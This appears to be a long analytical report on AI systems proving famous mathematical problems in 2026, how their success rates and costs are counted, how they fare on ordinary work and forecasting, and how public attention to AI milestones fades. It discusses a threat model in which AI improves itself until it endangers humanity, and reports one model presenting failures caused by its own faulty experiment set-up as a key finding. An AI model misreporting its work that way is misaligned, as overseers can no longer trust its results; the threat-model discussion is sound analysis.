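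Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that for a human the intermediate result would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis.

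### What mathematicians found in the papers

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body of mathematicians, advised OpenAI not to wait until humans had verified, or even understood, every result, and OpenAI published the papers before people had checked them all. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard supported this because people waste their effort if they keep working on a theorem that already has a proof.

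By 8 October, OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). This is a share of the manuscripts, although Leech and colleagues present it as a share of the problems. The share of problems with at least one fully formalized solution could be higher or lower.

The quasi-Riemann theorem is among the formalized results. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's shared library, so a specialist can quickly see that it has the right meaning. At least one outsider has repeated the check.

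Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. At least 2.4% of the 722 therefore had errors, and the share may be higher because few people could have read many of the papers by then. Leech and colleagues point out that needing repairs is normal for research mathematics.

But errors can spread, because some of the papers rely on others in the same release. The sign error was in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two used that manuscript's construction. A more important example is OpenAI's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The paper uses two other new results from the release, including the converse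 theorem for elliptic curves, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either one.

Mathematicians who recognized their own work in the papers were often impressed by how the model had used it. Roman Sauer has a favourite technique, which is to replace a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that this technique and two papers that applied it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative and says he was stunned.

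Readers had found similar combinations in the ten results that OpenAI released in August. Scientific American reported that the key step of one proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine concluded that the model's strength was patience in assembling pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. Sauer's example suggests that this contrast is too sharp, because recognizing that a technique fits a distant problem is a large part of what mathematicians mean by creativity.

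The writing was often poor. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an August paper that covers routine set-up at length and then introduces its crucial idea in Section 4 without emphasis. Yuen gained no understanding of the result from the Lean proof. A reader who only wants to know whether the August theorems are true can compare the twelve formal statements OpenAI listed with the intended ones, instead of reading 249 pages of proof.

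### Counting the failures

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, a figure that The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also attributes to the company. This makes it possible to calculate how much a success rate depends on the denominator. Among the problems in the release, the share with a full solution is

234 / 372 ≈ 63%.

Among all the problems the model tried, it is

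234 / 4,000 ≈ 6%.

If partial solutions count too, the second figure rises to 372 / 4,000, or about 9%. The proofs are the same in every case.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of each solution. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true figure could be higher, because the three-hour average covers only the published results, and unsuccessful attempts may run longer. Even so, a solution is cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

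Solving 6% of a collection of hard open problems is extraordinary by the standards of any earlier year. But the rate depends on which problems are in the collection, so it cannot be compared directly with the rate for another. It would have been higher if the collection had included more questions that few people had spent much time on. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the 4,000 problems or which ones the model failed to solve.

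Outsiders have only rumours about how many problems OpenAI tried in order to get the ten August results. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on Mastodon, repeated one that put the number at about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. Even if that number is right, the rate could have been higher, because OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the ten "a selection", so the company may have had other successes that it did not publish.

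### Lists fixed in advance

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the problems before any system tries them and reporting every attempt. The table compares this approach with OpenAI's two releases.

| Test | Problems tried | Solved | What outsiders know about the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September run | 6 Millennium problems and some others | 1 of the 6 | Which of the 6 failed, but not the effort on each |
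| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | Roughly how many |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2, by GPT-6 Astra | Every problem and the budget for each |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | Every problem |

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 10%. The 6% from the October release is well within that range, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the October model worked on different problems and did not have to write every proof in Lean. Still, 234 solutions seem more impressive than 2 mostly because they came from a much longer list of problems.

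The First Proof figure needs care for another reason. It counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, which is a much easier standard than success by one particular system. Four systems that each solved 26% of the problems, independently of one another, would together solve

1 − 0.74^4 ≈ 70%.

Real systems tend to succeed on the same problems, so the best of the four probably did better than 26%, but the combined score cannot show by how much. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems with one model. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of the answers were probably correct. This rate is for a single system, but OpenAI calculated it itself, after feedback from experts. The First Proof problems had already been solved, so the people who wrote them knew that a proof could be found.

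Epoch AI has a second list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the results AI systems had achieved by July as an existence proof that these systems can make highly significant contributions to research. The list is meant to show the significance of the problems AI systems solve, so Epoch sorts its problems into tiers with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians. Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run and access to code and web search. A program checks the answer, and Epoch adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

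A million tokens is a small budget. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130,000 times as many, so a model that scored zero on this list might still succeed with a larger search. Four runs do give some idea of a model's reliability, though.

The first problem on the list to be solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it was in the "Moderately Interesting" category, and Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who do not work for Epoch, got the solution from a model. Epoch welcomes outside submissions, but nobody knows how many other people tried the list's problems with AI and gave up. The number of solved problems is therefore a good record of what AI can do with any amount of help, but only Epoch's own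 runs give a success rate.

The public records of AI work on Erdős problems have the same limitation on a larger scale. Volunteers list solutions, partial results and some failures. Because contributors decide what to report, readers can't calculate how often AI systems succeed, though they can find out whether one has solved a particular problem.

Outside evaluators also have trouble getting access to the strongest models. Epoch mainly tests flagship models that companies have released, while the models behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results were still internal. The advisory group whose publication advice OpenAI followed had also asked companies to stop testing proprietary models on advanced mathematical problems. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs such tests to develop tools for scientists. If it had agreed, the public would not have seen the October results or the count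 of 4,000 attempts. A company could address part of the group's objection by letting an outside group choose the problems and publish every result, while keeping the model private.

Any list of open problems also becomes less useful as a test over time, because evaluators have to drop a problem or score it separately once its solution is public. With hundreds of solutions appearing in a single day, they will need to replace problems much faster.

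## What the proofs say about other abilities and the pace of progress

Shortly after Alpöge released his proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis had been "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If he is right, the proof matters far outside mathematics. Whether he is right depends on whether the ability behind the proof carries over to other work, and on how much we can infer about the speed of progress from one early result.

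### The warning-sign argument

Yudkowsky's post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is only two paragraphs and a few sentences long, but it contains a five-step argument:

1. Over three decades, people named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other single challenge as a sign that AI had become dangerous.
2. AI has now helped to prove it. Because people chose this problem beforehand, nobody can object that AI merely picked off famous problems that happened to be easy for it.
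3. The methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".
4. Making better AI is one of the things that people can test.
5. AI may therefore soon improve itself until it threatens human survival, and nobody can predict when.

He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, which the same process can reach. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is already done at 15%, so the comparison is stronger than it looks. But physicists can calculate how much work remains, and nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

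There is good evidence that people named the problem in advance. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, links to an older post in which Yudkowsky himself described it as a dangerous threshold. Andrew Sutherland's remark that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis dates from 2024, according to the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

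The best-known early example fits the argument less well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into "computronium", material arranged to do as much computing as possible (recounted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). His story is about an AI pursuing a harmless-sounding goal without limit. He needed a very hard problem for it, but he was not predicting that any AI able to solve that problem would be dangerous.

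Häggström also found a reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis was unique. He had meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another case of someone naming it in advance, but when he checked, Alexander's example was P versus NP. If an AI had settled P versus NP first, people could have found old warnings about that problem instead. Naming a problem beforehand therefore removes much of the selection that makes successes hard to interpret, but not all of it, because several problems could have served as the example.

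Some people concluded, more reassuringly, that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's fears. Soares conceded the point but added that "radically more efficient AI algos" might also be easier to find than expected. This is a fair warning against relying on how hard a task seems, but it is weak evidence about AI algorithms, because experts could have misjudged one famous problem in number theory for reasons unrelated to computing.

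The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. A test is most useful for training an AI system if it is fast, cheap and hard to cheat, and Lean comes close to that ideal. Some parts of AI research have similar tests. For example, a programmer can measure within seconds whether new code runs faster. But finding out whether a training method works on the largest models can take weeks and cost a great deal of money, and no program can determine which of a hundred experiments is worth running.

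Häggström thinks the ability will transfer. He argues that mathematics has much in common with AI research, and he notes that AI also made tremendous advances in software engineering and cybersecurity over the past year. He believes that AI systems may be good enough to start improving themselves within months. But software and security work can also be tested quickly and fairly clearly, so his examples are better evidence that the ability transfers to testable work than that it transfers to AI research as a whole.

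Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. He does not commit to this view, and he also thinks the proof may foreshadow faster progress in AI.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

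In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on the work of its own staff, giving each model 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

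Epoch then checked the output against the requirements its employees have to meet for each task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every submission, so the score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work.

One mistake is especially relevant to Yudkowsky's fourth step. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran and produced numbers, so an automatic check for code errors might well have passed it, but a competent researcher would have noticed that the set-up was at fault.

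Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met its standard for employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself by judging its own results.

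AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator removes each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, including architecture, animation, audio and product design. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's version at least as good.

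When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, which would be about 99 projects. The score on this work, which no program can grade, rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months.

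This rise rules out the strongest version of the view that AI is improving only in mathematics and code, but it does not show that skill in mathematics caused the improvement in other work. Developers train their models on many kinds of work at once, and the Center for AI Safety also gave the July models better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task.

AI systems have also caught up with professional forecasters of world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. In the summer of 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster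 de Neufville (2026) writes that he had doubted language models were suited to forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but changed his mind because of the open problems they solved.

Forecasting differs greatly from number theory because it requires broad knowledge of politics and society. But every forecasting question eventually has a definite answer, and Yudkowsky expects AI to master tasks of that kind.

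A clear test does not guarantee mastery, however. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, a player knows immediately whether a run has succeeded. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty, six months after the leading models struggled to win at all. At the highest difficulty it wins 17%, while the best human players win an estimated 85%. Developers may never have trained the model for this game. A clear test therefore indicates what developers could train a model to do, which can be much more than a particular model can do today.

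*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people, all built from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

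Unreliability does less damage in mathematics, where a proof checker can throw out a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works. In most jobs, somebody has to find the errors. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole job without an error in only

0.97^20 ≈ 54%

of cases.

Research judgement is harder to test. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models and found that two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

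With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so these differences between models may be noise. But the newer models showed no sign of better judgement, even though AI went from settling the unit distance conjecture in May to settling the Riemann hypothesis in November.

The results on research proposals suggest that models are weaker at deciding what is worth asking. This gives some support to an objection that a fellow researcher raised with Häggström in late November, that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström dismisses the objection as moving the goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026). It does look that way, since the objection came less than a week after the proof, and hardly any human mathematician has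 posed such a question either.

### One model across several tests

Results from different models are hard to compare, so the table shows how a single model, GPT-6 Astra, did on five of the tests.

| Test | Who or what decides | GPT-6 Astra | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Known answers | 97.6% | About 5% for the best model in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean and a stricter checker | 3% | 0% for four other models |
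| *Slay the Spire*, highest difficulty | The game | 17% of runs won | About 85% for the best players |
| Epoch's own work | Human graders | 65% of requirements, no task accepted | 100% for acceptable work |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | About 21% of projects | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 |

A near-perfect score on one of the hardest mathematics tests is clearly a poor guide to the other scores in the table, although the percentages measure different things. Even in programming, the model that leads in mathematics doesn't always lead. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

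The business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with very uneven abilities. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the label and reports that the model also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, a field close to mathematics.

None of these scores comes from a system that produced one of the famous proofs. OpenAI used an unreleased model for Navier–Stokes, and Häggström writes that Alpöge also used an unreleased model for the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs also took thousands of agents or an expert's guidance, whereas the models Epoch tested worked alone with a single attempt. The systems that found the proofs may be better at ordinary work than these scores suggest, and better still with more attempts and expert help.

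Of Yudkowsky's assumptions, the one with the weakest evidence is that the ability to do testable work extends to AI research, because models still design bad experiments and judge ideas poorly. But AI research could speed up even if models never learn to judge ideas, provided that people do the judging. This is roughly how the Riemann proof came about. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). AI companies employ many skilled researchers who could work in the same way.

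### Whether greater ability means greater danger

Snider accepts most of Yudkowsky's argument. He agrees that models able to make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, but he does not think this should make anyone more afraid of a catastrophe.

His main reason is that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world, although developers were trying to achieve both. He thinks this was luck, but it leaves time for people to use AI to work out how to keep later systems safe. He also argues that Claude behaved well. It did not give up, steer Alpöge towards an easier problem or break into anyone's computer to look for a solution. A system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also help researchers understand the billions of features inside an AI model.

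The evidence that Claude behaved well is limited. Snider infers it partly from the lack of reports of bad behaviour, and there is no full public record of Claude's work on the proof. He describes Claude as trustworthy enough to run unsupervised for weeks, but the Riemann proof is not a good test of that because Alpöge was guiding the work.

Random Developer, a commenter on Snider's post, raised the more basic objection that superhuman research ability is good news for safety only if there is a solution to find. In the commenter's view, the proof is excellent news if making a superintelligent system reliably safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis. If safety is much harder to achieve, or impossible, the same ability will speed up the development of dangerous systems long before it produces a way to control them. The results on research proposals point to another difficulty,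 because Lean can check a proof, but people disagree about what would count as evidence that a method for controlling AI works.

### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters expected AI to solve a famous problem eventually, but not in 2026. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the paper came out.

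The event happened before 2040, so the forecast was not strictly wrong. But if the chance had been the same in each of the 15 years, a total of 60% would mean about 6% a year. Few of the experts can have expected a solution within twelve months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows that the panel was also asked about 2027 and 2030.

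On the forecasting site Metaculus, 230 people put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem at 38% in November 2025, in answer to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). They were forecasting who would solve it first and did not have to guess the year. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was much stricter, requiring an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035, but only half of the probability fell between a date before 2030 and August 2045. OpenAI's announcement did not meet the journal condition, so a date years away could still prove accurate.

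The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were further off. In July 2026, the Metaculus estimate was in the 2040s, and days before the proof it was 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Häggström notes that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before Alpöge's announcement. The odds on prediction markets, where people bet money on events, were also low.

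Williams reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years, about 4% a year, so the superforecasters had already allowed for faster progress. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise can't show that a forecaster was badly calibrated. The other forecasters' errors add less evidence than they seem to, because the same few results surprised everyone.

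Claude did much worse. When asked about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The superforecasters had given 200 times Claude's probability, although for a broader question. According to Mowshowitz, Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

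There had been earlier signs of progress. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, though it had not proved the hypothesis itself. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis followed in October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

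Earlier results had led some people to think a proof might come soon. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, somebody at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that after the October result, nobody should be sure of such things any more. A commenter on his blog had bet a penny that the hypothesis would be settled by the end of 2027. But so many people were guessing that somebody was bound to be right.

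### The odds on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, attention turned to P versus NP. The software writer Patrick McKenzie noted that the chance of a solution before 2028, as estimated by a prediction market, had risen from 5% to above 50% in a week.

Mowshowitz called this an overreaction. He objected most clearly to the market's 16% chance of a verified solution before the end of 2026, which was only 37 days away. But he thought the original 5% had been too low, and he had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He considered the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 still too low.

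The Riemann proof may not have been the only cause. On the night of 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs five hours apart. The result settles a version of P versus NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. It means that some polynomials that are easy to describe take an enormous number of these operations to compute.

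A proof in a field close to P versus NP is better evidence about that problem than a proof about prime numbers. The two proofs arrived within days of each other, so the change in price does not measure how much traders learned from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone.

### How much a second result should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a new result should shift someone's beliefs. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose an observer considers two possibilities, that AI progress is fast or that it is slow, and gives fast progress a 20% chance. The observer also thinks that an AI proof of a certain famous problem by the end of 2026 has a probability of 0.2 if progress is fast and 0.01 if it is slow. Then the proof appears. The new probability of fast progress is

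(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.04 / 0.048 ≈ 83%.

The jump is large because the proof was 20 times as likely under fast progress as under slow.

Now a second result arrives. After what has already happened, the observer thinks it had a probability of 0.6 under fast progress and 0.3 under slow. The calculation starts from the updated 83%:

(0.833 × 0.6) / (0.833 × 0.6 + 0.167 × 0.3) ≈ 91%.

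The first result raised the observer's belief by 63 percentage points, and the second by about 8. The second may be just as impressive as mathematics, but it does less to separate the two possibilities. It also comes as less of a surprise. The observer's overall probability for the first result was 0.048, or about 5%. For the second it was

0.833 × 0.6 + 0.167 × 0.3 = 0.55.

Someone who thought an event more likely than not has little reason to be shocked by it.

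Even a second result as informative as the first would have had a smaller effect, because the observer's belief was already high. If it too had been 20 times as likely under fast progress, the belief would have risen from 83% to 99%, or 16 points.

These conclusions depend on the first estimates. Suppose the observer had misjudged the problem, and an AI proof had a probability of 0.1 even under slow progress. The proof would then have raised the observer's belief in fast progress from 20% to only 33%. The suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected weakens the evidence for fast progress in the same way. The Remote Labor Index is useful here because a steep rise across 240 ordinary projects can't be the result of misjudging one mathematical problem.

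Related results are also weaker evidence of fast progress than independent ones. For example, the stronger Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann proof both came from Alpöge's work with Claude, so treating them as two independent signs of fast progress would count some of the evidence twice.

A smaller reaction to each new proof can therefore be reasonable, but people may also react less because they are bored or have stopped paying attention. Their forecasts would help to tell these explanations apart. People who have learned from the earlier results will have moved their expected dates earlier, as the traders did for P versus NP, while people who have merely grown used to the news will still give the old dates.

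## How attention to Deep Blue, AlphaGo and ChatGPT rose and fell

When people say that the public "got used to" an AI achievement, they may mean that readers had finished with one story, reacted less to each new story of the same kind, changed their minds about what the achievement proved, or turned to other news. The best-known AI milestones before the proofs of 2026 show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

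### Four kinds of fading

| Kind of fading | What happens | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | Attention falls after one event | Daily searches, page views or articles about that event |
| Habituation | Each further event of the same kind gets a weaker response | The same measure, for the same public, across several comparable events |
| Shifting standard | People stop counting a feat as impressive or intelligent once a machine has done it | Answers to the same question before and after the feat |
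| Displacement | Other news takes the attention away | Similar events on busy and quiet news days |

Attention decay and habituation can occur separately. Suppose three similar AI achievements draw 1,000, 500 and 250 articles on their first days, and coverage of each then halves every three days. Attention decays at the same speed each time, but the drop in first-day coverage from 1,000 to 250 articles indicates habituation. If all three had started at 1,000, there would be no habituation, however quickly coverage of each faded.

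Habituation is the hardest of the four to establish because no two achievements are alike. A later one may draw less attention because it is less important, is advertised less or coincides with an election. Even if attention fell steadily across comparable achievements, that would not prove that people were bored, since they may reasonably have come to expect such results.

### How researchers measure decay

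The simplest measure of decay is the half-life, the time in which attention falls by half:

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here A₀ is the attention at the peak, t the time since the peak and h the half-life. As an invented example, take an article with 100,000 views on its best day and a half-life of 3 days. After 14 days, its daily views are down to

100,000 × 2^(−14/3) ≈ 3,900,

or about 4% of the peak.

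To estimate a half-life, researchers plot the logarithm of daily views against time. If attention falls exponentially, the points lie on a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter half-life. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, did this for Wikipedia articles about plane crashes. They fitted three straight segments to the first 50 days after each peak. The first segment usually ended after 3 to 10 days, and neither its length nor its steepness depended on how many people died. In the English edition, the number of deaths affected the height of the peak only for crashes that killed more than about 40 people. A bigger event can therefore attract far more readers even if attention to it fades just as quickly.

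Published half-lives are not always comparable. García-Gavilanes and colleagues calculate theirs as 1 divided by the slope. If the slope is based on natural logarithms, this is the time attention takes to fall to 37% of its starting level, so a value of 3 days corresponds to a half-life of 2.1 days by the formula above.

The straight line also doesn't last, because attention usually levels off above zero. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracks mentions of 2,362 people after their deaths. A steady background level plus a burst that followed a power law, falling steeply at first and then ever more slowly, described the mentions best. In the news, the burst dropped below the background level after 14 days. A power law has no fixed half-life. With the news exponent of 1.34, the burst takes about 16 hours to halve from its level on day 1, but nearly 7 days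 from its level on day 10. A comparison of two events therefore has to measure both over the same period after the event.

A later event can also revive attention to an earlier one. In March 2015, a pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in the Alps. Over the next few days, more people than usual read the Wikipedia article on American Airlines Flight 587, an older crash, although neither crash's article linked to the other. *Memory Remains* (2016) uses this case to show how attention flows from new events to past ones. A rise in page views for an old AI milestone may likewise reflect interest in a new one.

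### Why attention falls

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, tried to measure how fast novelty wears off. They used Digg, a website where about a million users voted for news stories. In their model, the number of votes N grows from one minute to the next according to

N_t = (1 + r_t X_t) N_{t−1}.

X_t is a random growth rate, which is always positive because people who know a story pass it on. The novelty factor r_t starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Wu and Huberman followed 1,110 popular stories minute by minute and estimated that r_t fell below 0.03 within three hours.

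They give the half-life of novelty as 69 minutes, meaning the time in which a story uses up half of its total novelty effect. On their fitted curve, the novelty factor has by then fallen to about 11% of its starting value, so this half-life is not the same quantity as h in the formula above.

Stories stayed on Digg's front page for one to two hours, so attention to them could have fallen because users lost interest or because they stopped seeing them. *Attention and Visibility in an Information Rich World* (2013) compares how people responded to links of different ages and finds no sign that novelty mattered on Twitter. The evidence for Digg was less clear, because it covered only the hours before a story reached the front page. Much of the apparent loss of interest may therefore come from how websites arrange their pages. Attention to an AI story could likewise fall because editors replace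 it after a day.

Over years instead of hours, attention declines in two phases. Candia and colleagues (2019) studied citations of scientific papers and patents, and online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies. They found that the sum of two exponentials fits all of them:

C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt)

"The universal decay of collective memory and attention" attributes the fast part of the decline in attention to conversation and the slow part to written and other records. The conversation phase lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. For songs, films and biographies, the study compared items of different ages at a single moment rather than following each item over time, so some of the apparent decay could be a difference between generations of songs or athletes.

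These curves cannot predict how long an AI result will stay in the news. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) points out that a model of yearly changes does not apply to daily changes, and proposes a separate model for daily Wikipedia views. But the yearly pattern suggests that a milestone can keep a small, lasting audience after people stop talking about it.

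Public attention has come to fade faster in several media. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted et al., 2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter hour by hour. A hashtag stayed in this group for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and for 11.9 hours in 2016. The average peak stayed about as high, but hashtags rose to it and fell from it faster. Similar changes appeared in a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments, but hardly any appeared in scientific citations or Wikipedia traffic.

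Their explanation is that topics compete for limited attention, much as species compete for food. In their model, a topic grows because people imitate each other, then shrinks as people tire of it and newer topics take over. When people produce and consume content faster, they tire of each topic sooner. The model reproduces the Twitter data well, and weekly tweets with top hashtags doubled from two million to four million over the period. The explanation is therefore plausible, though other models might fit too.

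This acceleration makes AI milestones from different years harder to compare. If people discussed a 2016 achievement for less time than a 2013 one, the reason may be that they were moving faster through every subject. To show that people were getting used to AI in particular, researchers would have to compare attention to each milestone with attention to unrelated news from the same year.

### Deep Blue, 1997

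Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost a rematch in New York in May 1997. The press treated the rematch as a duel between humanity and machines. Newsweek called it "the brain's last stand," and CNN gave hourly updates, according to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007).

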